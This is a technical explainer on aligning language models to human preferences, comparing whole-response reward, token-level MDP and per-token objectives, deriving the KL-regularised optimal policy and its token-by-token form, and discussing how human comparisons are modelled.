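# Aligning language models to human preferences: reward over a whole response compared with separate objectives for each token

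## How generating a response is turned into a decision problem

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to write responses people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare finished responses, a second model learns to predict which one they will choose, and developers then train the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning trains a model to choose actions that earn a reward, so applying it to text requires defining an action. An action can be the whole response or a single token, which is a small piece of text, with the reward still counted over the whole response. A different approach drops the overall reward and gives each token its own objective, based on the text before it.

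### Tokens, prefixes and responses

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit. The complete output for a prompt $x$ is the response $y$, and the prompt plus the tokens generated so far is the prefix. The model is a policy, $\pi$, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token.

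By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a response of $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each at its own prefix:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The equation is exact and does not assume that the tokens are independent, since each factor depends on everything before it. Changing the probabilities at one prefix therefore also changes how often the model reaches later prefixes. For example, a model that becomes more likely to open with "Unfortunately" will write more refusals, even if its probabilities after that word stay the same.

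### From comparisons to a reward

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, so that it replies to questions instead of continuing the text. Then they collect comparisons from annotators, who read several responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

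From these pairs the developers fit a reward model $R(x, y)$. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. The link between that number and the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

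Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. When two scores differ by 1, the predicted chance that annotators choose the higher-scoring response is about 73%, and when they differ by 2, it is about 88%. Fitting $R$ means minimising $-\log \sigma(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l))$ over all the pairs. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The formula has no term for individual tokens.

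In the last step the language model trains on the reward. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[R(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over responses that the policy writes, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and it is zero when the two models agree. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score without restraint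 ends up exploiting its errors.

Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the penalty splits into one term per token, $\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The reward is a single number for the whole response, so it does not split this way.

### Three formulations

The simplest formulation follows directly from the objective above. It treats the prompt as the situation and the entire response as one action, which receives one reward. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, where a player pulls an arm, collects the payoff, and starts afresh with the next pull. This report calls it the *whole-response bandit*. Each possible response is an arm, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{500}$ arms for responses of 100 tokens. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human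 Feedback* (2026), presents the bandit as a simplification that many RLHF methods make of a fuller decision process.

That fuller process is the *token-level MDP*. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and rewards along the way. For language models, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, set it out, each state $s_t$ is a prefix: the prompt $x$ plus the tokens before position $t$. Choosing the token $y_t$ is the action $a_t$, and the transition simply appends that token. In most reinforcement learning the environment has dynamics of its own (a room cools when the heater is off), whereas here the next state follows with certainty from the action, and all the randomness sits in the policy. An episode is one response. The goal is to maximise the expected return, the sum of the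 rewards in the episode:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right], \qquad r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} R(x, y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every token pays its share of the KL penalty, and the last one also collects the reward model's score. (During an update, the usual code computes these rewards once and holds them fixed.)

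The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. According to Lambert, virtually all RLHF code sets it to 1, because the score judges the whole response and there is no principled reason to weight tokens by position. The sum of rewards stays finite without discounting because every response ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the final score of a 500-token response would be discounted to less than a hundredth of its size at the first token. Shen and colleagues mention that some implementations use a value slightly below 1 when they estimate each token's contribution, to reduce noise on long responses, but leave the final reward undiscounted.

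With $\gamma = 1$, the bandit and the MDP have the same objective. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write out why the expected return of the episode equals the expected reward of the response when the only reward comes at the end-of-sequence token. The objectives remain equal with the KL penalty, because the per-token terms sum to the penalty for the whole response. Both formulations therefore rank policies the same way. The MDP also defines quantities at intermediate prefixes, most importantly the value, which is the expected return from a prefix onward when a given policy generates the rest.

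*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual token-level MDP is effectively a bandit problem. Each state is just the record of past actions, the reward arrives only at the end, and the training of reasoning models that the paper examines spreads this reward evenly over all the tokens. The whole response is then a single arm of the bandit, built token by token. This describes the objective correctly, but the even spreading comes from the training algorithm and is not required by the MDP. The expected reward can differ greatly between two prefixes of the same response, and a method that estimates it for each prefix has information that a pure bandit method never computes.

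A *separate per-token objective* is a different thing altogether. At each prefix $s$ it asks for the next-token distribution that does best by some local standard, and it ignores what the choice does to later tokens. Ordinary next-token training on human-written answers has this form, since the text supplies every prefix and the model only has to predict what comes next. Another example is on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model supplies the standard. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) defines the loss as the average, over prefixes $s$ from the student's own responses, of

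$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The divergence here compares only two distributions over the next token. *Muted Distillation* (2026) reduces computation by evaluating only the token the student sampled, which receives the signal $\log \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$. The tokens the student sampled earlier determine the prefix, but the update treats that prefix as fixed.

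### One response under all three

Suppose someone asks whether the library is open tomorrow, and the model answers "Closed on Sundays". For simplicity, each word is one token, and the end-of-sequence token is the fourth. The reward model gives the response a score of 2, and $\beta = 0.1$. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability under policy / reference / teacher | Whole-response bandit | Token-level MDP: reward | Token-level MDP: return from here on | Separate per-token signal |
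|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.3 | none | −0.07 | 1.95 | −0.69 |
| on | 0.9 / 0.9 / 0.9 | none | 0 | 2.02 | 0 |
| Sundays | 0.4 / 0.5 / 0.6 | none | +0.02 | 2.02 | +0.41 |
| end of sequence | 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.8 | none | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Whole response | 0.173 / 0.108 / 0.130 | 1.95 | 1.95 (sum) | | |

In the bandit, individual tokens have no reward, and the whole response earns 2 minus a penalty of 0.05. The total is the same in the MDP, where the word "on" has a reward of zero but the tokens after it bring a return of 2.02. The values in the last column depend only on where the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's, not on the reward model.

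If the third word is instead "Mondays", which is false, and the score drops to −1, the returns for "Closed" and "on" fall by about 3, while their separate per-token signals do not change. Neither behaviour is obviously better, because the separate objective cannot account for what a token leads to, and the return of a single episode penalises "Closed" for a mistake made two words later. Averaging returns over many continuations of the same prefix would remove most of that undeserved penalty, which is the reason for estimating values.

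### What "token-level" means

Standard practice mixes the first two formulations. The reward model is trained on whole responses, as in a bandit. Classical RLHF then trains the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. PPO runs token by token on the reward sequence in the table. A separate network, the critic, estimates the value of each prefix, assuming the current policy writes the continuation. PPO uses these estimates to compute each token's advantage, which is how much better the token is than the policy's average choice at that prefix.

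Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, call this mixture "an interesting contradiction". It had already appeared in 2023, when Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, defined a decision process with tokens as actions and, a few lines later, called the full sequence the action, "casting the problem as contextual bandits". Given the equality that Han and Hu state, the mixture looks more like a division of labour than a contradiction, but it does leave a gap. When Rafailov and colleagues write the Bradley-Terry formula for the MDP, they replace $R(x, y)$ with the sum of the token rewards. Comparisons of two responses therefore give information only about the totals, not about how a total is divided among the tokens.

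The label "token-level" is therefore ambiguous. In much of the literature it refers to the token-level MDP, which accounts for later rewards. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for instance, describes both a "token-level view" and a "completion-level view", and its token-level view still includes the final reward for the completed text. Elsewhere the label refers to a separate objective at each prefix, which ignores what follows. A reward at every token is consistent with either sense, because an MDP can also have rewards at every token and add them up. The word "advantage" doesn't always imply future return either. *Muted Distillation* uses it for the difference between teacher and student log-probabilities at a single token.

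An objective over the whole response and separate objectives for each token can lead to different policies, even from the same token scores. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that learns from several teachers at once, where a token's score is a weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. To match the teachers over whole responses, the student's probability for a token must be proportional to that score multiplied by a value that sums over all possible continuations. Normalising the scores at each prefix without that value generally gives a different policy.

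Disputes over token-level training tend to conflate three questions. The first is what people's comparisons measure. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes a single score for the finished text, but annotators may be responding to something else. The second is whether training should aim for the distribution over responses that maximises reward minus penalty, or for another, such as a teacher's. The third is how training can find that distribution when it can adjust only next-token probabilities, often with just one number per response as feedback. Someone can hold that preferences concern only complete responses and still train with a signal at every token, provided the signals lead to the right distribution.

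## The best policy for the whole response, written as a rule for each token

For a given reward, reference model and $\beta$, exactly one policy maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty. A short formula gives this policy's probability for every complete response, and the formula can be rewritten exactly as a rule for choosing each next token.

### The optimum over complete responses

Take one prompt $x$ and treat the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ as free numbers, one for each possible response, that must sum to one. The quantity to maximise is

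$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[R(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ takes care of the constraint. Differentiating with respect to a single $\pi(y \mid x)$ and setting the result to zero gives

$$R(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every response, $\pi(y \mid x)$ has to be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp(R(x, y)/\beta)$. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one:

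$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x, y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

The same shape turns up across statistics and physics. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, write it as a base distribution multiplied by the exponential of a negative energy, and they get it from the same kind of Lagrangian. Here the reference model is the base and $-R/\beta$ is the energy. (Readers who know Bayes' rule will see a prior multiplied by a likelihood.)

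A zero derivative only shows that $\pi^*$ is a candidate. To confirm that it is the maximum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and put that into $J$. The reference model cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, and its score is $\beta \log Z(x)$. Any other policy scores lower by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

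The optimal policy is sensitive to $\beta$ because the reward is divided by $\beta$ inside an exponential. If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. A response that the reference model never writes stays at probability zero, however high its reward. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, since the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator. The Bradley-Terry fit leaves this constant undetermined, but its value therefore doesn't matter here.

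### Splitting the formula into next-token rules

Any distribution over responses fixes the next-token probabilities. At a prefix $s$, the probability of token $a$ is the total probability of all responses that begin with $s$ and then $a$, divided by the total for all responses that begin with $s$. When the distribution is $\pi^*$, both $Z(x)$ and the reference probability of $s$ itself cancel in this division. What remains are sums over the ways of finishing the response, which the following quantity collects:

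$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_{z} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid s)\, \exp\big(R(s, z)/\beta\big)$$

Here $z$ runs over every possible continuation of $s$ up to the end-of-sequence token, and $R(s, z)$ is the reward of the response that results. Let $Q^*(s, a)$ stand for the value of $V^*$ once $a$ has joined the prefix or, if $a$ ends the response, for the reward itself. The next-token rule is then

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

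Listing all continuations is unnecessary in principle, because grouping them by their first token turns the definition of $V^*$ into a recursion:

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(Q^*(s, a)/\beta\big)$$

This is the soft Bellman equation. Where the ordinary Bellman equation in reinforcement learning takes the largest $Q$ among the available actions, the soft version takes a kind of average weighted towards the largest, more strongly as $\beta$ shrinks. The calculation starts from finished responses, whose rewards are known, and works back one token at a time to the prompt, where $V^*(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$.

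Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, state the same rule and recursion for a language model that may receive a reward $r(s, a)$ at any token, in which case $Q^*$ is that reward plus the value of the next prefix. Other papers keep the books differently. Rafailov and colleagues and Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, count $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)$ as part of $Q^*$, so their rule reads $\exp((Q^* - V^*)/\beta)$ with no reference probability in front. The policy is the same. (The whole-response formula in *From r to Q* also lacks the division by $\beta$, so it is correct as printed only when $\beta = 1$.)

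$V^*(s)$ is the expected reward from $s$ onward, minus the remaining KL penalty, when the *optimal* policy writes the continuation. A different policy would give a different value.

Taking logarithms in the next-token rule gives $\beta \log(\pi^*(a \mid s)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$, the optimal advantage of the token. Summing these advantages over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves $R(x, y) - V^*(x)$. This is the whole-response formula, so the product of the token probabilities is exactly the optimal distribution over responses. Zhou and colleagues stop the sum partway through the response and get $V^*(s) - V^*(x)$, the change in value since the prompt, which they use to rank unfinished responses during a search.

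There is another way to arrive at the token rule. Stand at one prefix and choose a next-token distribution to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^*(s, a) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

This is the original problem with tokens in place of responses, so it has the same kind of solution, which is $\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)$. The expression also has the form of a separate objective for each token. The scores $Q^*(s, a)$ are fixed numbers that already account for what follows each token, so the optimisation at $s$ doesn't need to look ahead. If the scores are right, optimising each token separately therefore gives the same policy as optimising the whole response, and the disagreement over token-level training is largely about where the scores come from.

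### Every score of a finished response is a return

An MDP gives a reward at each step, and that reward can depend only on the current state and action. Qualities such as consistency and good structure belong to a text as a whole, so the reward can capture them only if the state records enough of the text. In many MDPs, the state leaves out the history that such a reward would need. In chess, for example, a state that records only the board can't support a reward that depends on repetition, because the pieces don't show whether the same position has come up twice before.

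In the token-level MDP, the state is the entire prefix, so the last state and the last token together make up the complete response. A reward on the last token can therefore depend on anything in the text, including a contradiction between the first and last sentences. If the only reward is $R(x, y)$ on the last token, the return equals $R(x, y)$ for any $R$. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) converts the one-action problem in this way. Conversely, any set of token rewards adds up to a score for the whole response. The two formulations can therefore express the same preferences when the reward comes at the end. Both have the same problem if people's judgements don't amount to a single score per response.

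The prefixes also form a tree, so exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) points out that this is very uncommon even among deterministic MDPs, and uses it to show that comparing how often two policies visit each prefix gives the same KL divergence as adding up their next-token divergences along the way. Rafailov and colleagues need the property to prove that token reward functions and optimal $Q$-functions correspond one to one. The proof works backward from the end of the response, which is possible because generation can never return to an earlier prefix.

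Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) state the equivalence most strongly in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They propose an alignment method with a chi-squared penalty and prove how its error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. They prove this for the bandit, then remark that from a statistical perspective the token-level MDP is "identical to the contextual bandit formulation", with the token sequence as one composite action, so their theorem carries over unchanged. The equivalence is only statistical. Both formulations use labels on complete responses, so the data hold the same information about the best policy. The theorem doesn't cover how much computation it takes to find that policy, or whether estimates at intermediate prefixes speed up the search.

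### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose every response has two tokens. The first is A or B and the second is c or d. The reference model gives each option a probability of one half, so each of the four responses has probability 0.25. The rewards are 2 for Ac, −2 for Ad, and 1 for both Bc and Bd, and $\beta = 1$.

The exponentials of the rewards are 7.389, 0.135, 2.718 and 2.718, which sum to 12.961. Dividing each by the sum gives optimal probabilities of 0.570 for Ac, 0.010 for Ad, and 0.210 each for Bc and Bd. The optimal policy therefore chooses A first with probability 0.581.

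The backward calculation gives the same answer:

$$V^*(\mathrm{A}) = \log\left(\tfrac12 e^{2} + \tfrac12 e^{-2}\right) = 1.3250, \qquad V^*(\mathrm{B}) = \log\left(\tfrac12 e^{1} + \tfrac12 e^{1}\right) = 1$$

$$V^*(x) = \log\left(\tfrac12 e^{1.3250} + \tfrac12 e^{1}\right) = 1.1756$$

The rule for the first token gives A a probability of $\tfrac12 e^{1.3250 - 1.1756} = 0.581$. After A, the rule gives c a probability of $\tfrac12 e^{2 - 1.3250} = 0.982$, and the product of the two probabilities is the 0.570 found above.

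The optimal value of the first token can be replaced with the average reward when the reference model writes the rest, which is easier to estimate. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), which steers a frozen model during generation, defines the value of a prefix this way and notes that its token-by-token formulation is more restrictive than the whole-response one. The average is 0 for A, halfway between 2 and −2, and 1 for B, so the rule gives A a probability of $1/(1 + e) = 0.269$. The rule gets the second token right, because nothing comes after that token and its score is the reward.

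A cruder rule uses only the immediate reward. Both options for the first token have zero reward, so the policy leaves them at their reference probabilities. The table compares the three rules, with the second token chosen optimally in each case.

| Score for the first token | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value $V^*$ | 1.325 | 1 | 0.581 | 1.176 |
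| Average over reference continuations | 0 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.976 |
| Immediate reward only | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.163 |

Using the average does worse than using no lookahead. The average is calculated as if the policy picked d half the time after A, but the policy that writes the second token picks c 98% of the time. Under that policy, A is the better first token, worth 1.325 compared with 1 for the alternative. The average ranks them in the opposite order, so the rule incurs a KL penalty by shifting probability away from the better token. Leaving the first token's probabilities unchanged incurs no KL penalty at that token and gives up little reward.

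The identity for $J$ gives the exact loss from each mistake. With the second token optimal, the loss is the divergence between the rule's first-token distribution and the optimal one, which is 0.199 for the average rule and 0.013 for the reference. The average rule would be optimal if the reference model wrote the second token. The best probability for A would then be 0.269, and the objective would be 0.620.

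The order of the last two rows depends on the numbers. $V^*(s)$ is never below the average reward of the reference model's continuations, and the gap closes as $\beta$ grows, because a stronger penalty leaves the policy less freedom to avoid bad continuations. With $\beta = 10$, $V^*(\mathrm{A})$ is 0.199 and the optimum favours B. The average rule then reaches 0.6069, almost the best possible 0.6074, while leaving the first token at the reference gives 0.5993. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum opens with A more than 99.9% of the time, while the average rule opens with B just as reliably. The two rules favour different tokens whenever $\beta$ is below about 1.64. Averages over reference continuations are therefore safest when the policy stays close to the reference model.

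### What the equality requires

The first requirement is exact values of $Q^*$. Errors go through the same exponential as the reward, so overrating one token by 0.3 relative to the others multiplies its odds by about 20 when $\beta = 0.1$. Chow and colleagues bound the effect of such errors when a weighted mix of several policies' $Q$-functions replaces the correct one. Under their assumptions, the bound on the policy's divergence from the optimum at each prefix is proportional to the error in the mixed scores. Their bound on the lost return is looser and stays above zero even when that error is zero.

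Exact values can't be computed for real responses, because the recursion has to visit every prefix and the number of prefixes grows exponentially with the length of the response. Training methods instead estimate values from samples, usually from the current policy. Those values are wrong at first in the same way as the averages in the example, but they can improve along with the policy. After one round of the average rule, the policy picks c after A with probability 0.982. Scoring A again with continuations from this new policy, and subtracting their KL penalty, gives 1.928 − 0.603 = 1.325, which is the optimal value. A second round then gives the optimal first token. Longer responses need more rounds, and sampling adds noise to each round.

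The model must also be able to represent the best policy. The derivation treated the probabilities at each prefix as free numbers, but a neural network computes all of them from one set of weights. Suppose that in the example the model had to use the same probability of c after A as after B, so it could not combine 0.982 after A with 0.5 after B. Opening with A 58.1% of the time, the rate computed from the exact values, would then give at best 0.968. The best policy available to this model opens with A 68.0% of the time, uses c with probability 0.938, and reaches 0.984. The correct score for one token then depends on the probabilities the model has to use at other prefixes, and optimising each prefix separately with $Q^*$ no longer gives the best policy. The guarantee from Huang and colleagues requires that the class of policies contain the optimum for their penalty. They call this a standard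 assumption, and it is standard in the theory, but no one has verified it for a particular language model.

The whole-response formula also assumes deterministic transitions. If a tool or another person replies in the middle of an episode, the policy doesn't control the reply, but the formula would still raise the probability of replies that happen to lead to high reward, along with that of good tokens. No choice of tokens can do this, so the recursion has to take an ordinary average over the replies at that point.

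The split into token rules depends on the penalty being a KL divergence. Dai and Du show that, among the broad family of f-divergences, only KL leads to the exponential form. This form makes the constant for the whole prompt cancel at each prefix, so the best policy after A doesn't depend on the rewards after B. A chi-squared penalty, which penalizes the squared gap between $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and 1, lacks this property. In the example with a chi-squared penalty of strength 10 on whole responses, the best probability of c after A is 0.605. Raising the reward of both B responses from 1 to 5 moves it to 0.633, even though nothing after A has changed. With a KL penalty of the same strength, it is 0.599 in both cases.

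A different penalty may still be better, because the formula is optimal only for the reward it is given, and that reward may be wrong. Huang and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses. The reference model gives 50% to a decent response with reward 0.5, 5% to an excellent one with reward 1, 5% to a rare one with reward 0, and 40% to another with reward 0. If the data consist of ten comparisons, there is a 12% chance that neither of the 5% responses appears in them, and then the fitted reward model may swap their scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL optimum for the swapped rewards puts 94% of its probability on the rare worthless response. Huang and colleagues' penalty, which adds a chi-squared term to the KL term, puts about 26% there and most of the rest on the decent response.

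## What a human comparison of two responses measures

The formula for the best policy takes the reward as given, but in RLHF the reward comes from people's choices, so what it measures depends on how they choose. The standard assumption is that people are more likely to choose the option with the larger sum of reward. Direct tests of this assumption use simulated tasks, in which people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour that can end before the task is finished.

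### Summed reward and regret

A clip of this kind is a segment $\tau$, a run of $n$ actions from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$. Two models of how people compare segments share the Bradley-Terry form, with the probability of choosing $\tau_1$ over $\tau_2$ equal to $\sigma(S(\tau_1) - S(\tau_2))$. They differ in the score $S$. The partial-return model adds up the rewards inside the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead, which measures how far the segment falls short of the best possible decisions:

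$$S_{\text{partial}}(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t, a_t), \qquad S_{\text{regret}}(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big[Q^*(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_t)\big]$$

$V^*(s)$ is now the highest expected return from $s$ onward with no KL penalty, and $Q^*(s, a)$ is the same quantity after taking action $a$. Each bracket is an optimal advantage, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Regret is the second sum with its sign reversed. If every action has a certain outcome, the intermediate values cancel:

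$$S_{\text{regret}}(\tau) = S_{\text{partial}}(\tau) + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

The regret model therefore also counts how much the agent's prospects improved between the start and the end of the clip.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two paths on a grid where every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Both paths are two steps long, so both have a partial return of −2, and the partial-return model predicts an even split of choices. One path heads straight for the goal and has zero regret. The other heads away from it, wasting two steps and adding two more to the journey back, so its regret is 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the direct path 98% of the time. In another example, one car speeds towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, while a second car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher summed reward, because only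 the scrape has been penalised so far.

### A test with 50 people

Knox and colleagues compared the models using judgements from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

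The researchers had set the rewards themselves, so they could compute both scores for every path. On held-out judgements, the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice) was 0.69 for blind guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Partial return therefore gave the actual choice a typical probability of about 54%, and regret about 57%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. The stronger result is that the end of a path had its own influence. When they held the difference in summed reward constant, people still tended to choose the path that had improved the van's prospects more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

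The researchers also used the judgements to learn reward functions. With a few hundred judgements or more, both models led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90 judgements, the regret model did so more often.

Participants in this study could see the whole map and knew the rewards, but an annotator reading half an essay doesn't know the best ending or who will write it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, criticise the regret model on this point. A person who wrongly believes that a grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left leads back in on the right, may prefer a path that leads nowhere. A regret-based learner given the true map would infer that the person values the left edge for its own sake. Their alternative scores a segment by $\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_n)$, where $V$ is the value the person expects to follow, rightly or wrongly. They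 prove that fitting $r$ and $V$ together recovers the person's goals even when the expectations are mistaken, if the goals fit some reward function and choices between segments reflect the futures the person imagines. *SP3O* (2026), a method for learning from segments, also places its preference model between partial return and regret, on the grounds that viewers extrapolate from where a segment ends.

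A preference label also depends partly on the question and training given to the person who makes it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), groups of nine people judged the same pairs of paths but were asked different questions. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards partial return, compared with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?". Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect. People given the neutral question and no training already leaned towards regret, which left less room to move them further that way. In a separate experiment, groups of ten people learned to calculate either partial return or regret, and their choices shifted clearly towards the score they had learned.

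### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

A preference model is better if it fits human choices more closely, and also if choices made according to it carry enough information to work out the right behaviour. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons would determine which policies are optimal, and they prove that the regret model is identifiable. A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked segments show the best action in every state.

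Partial return has no such guarantee. One counterexample is a gamble, which can be adapted to a language model that must either guess an answer or admit ignorance. Suppose a wrong answer is worth −10, "I don't know" is worth 0, and a right answer is worth either 11 or 9. If the guess is right half the time, guessing is worth 0.5 on average in the first case and −0.5 in the second, so the best policy is to guess in the first case and to say "I don't know" in the second. But annotators who always choose the better response would choose a right answer over "I don't know", and "I don't know" over a wrong answer, in both cases. Real annotators are inconsistent, and the Bradley-Terry model uses the rate of inconsistency to estimate how far apart two responses are in value. At these values, however, it predicts that more than 99.9% of choices favour the right answer over "I don't know" in either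 case, so distinguishing the two cases would take a very large number of comparisons.

Comparing segments of equal length can also fail when tasks can end at different times. Adding the same constant to every step's reward shifts both segments' totals by the same amount, so it does not affect the comparison, but it can reverse the best behaviour. If each step on the grid earned a reward of 1 instead of −1, the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons of complete responses with different lengths do carry information about the constant, because the longer response gains more from it.

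Human comparisons also can't determine the discount factor when each segment contains a single action. There are no later rewards to discount, so the same choices are consistent with any discount factor, even though the best policy may depend on it.

### An advantage in place of a reward

Suppose people judge by regret, but developers fit the partial-return model, as standard RLHF does. The function whose sum over each segment explains the choices is then the optimal advantage $A^* = Q^* - V^*$, which the developers treat as a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that this mistake is less harmful than it sounds.

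If the developers learn $A^*$ exactly, there is no harm to the best policy. The best action in every state scores zero and all others score less, so an agent that collects these scores as rewards can't do better than a total of zero. It reaches zero by taking a best action every time. The value of every state is then zero, and the value of an action under the mistaken reward is

$$Q(s, a) = A^*(s, a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(s, a)$$

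The discount factor has no effect because it multiplies zero. Choosing the highest-scoring action at each step is optimal without a separate term for the future, because the score already accounts for later steps. Running a full reinforcement learning procedure on these scores would give the same policy but take more computation.

A learned approximation won't score the best action at exactly zero in every state, and these errors can mislead an agent that maximises the sum of the scores. Knox and colleagues traced the problem to loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. If some loop has a positive total, the agent will repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task, even when the best policy would continue forever. Choosing the highest-scoring action at each step avoids both problems.

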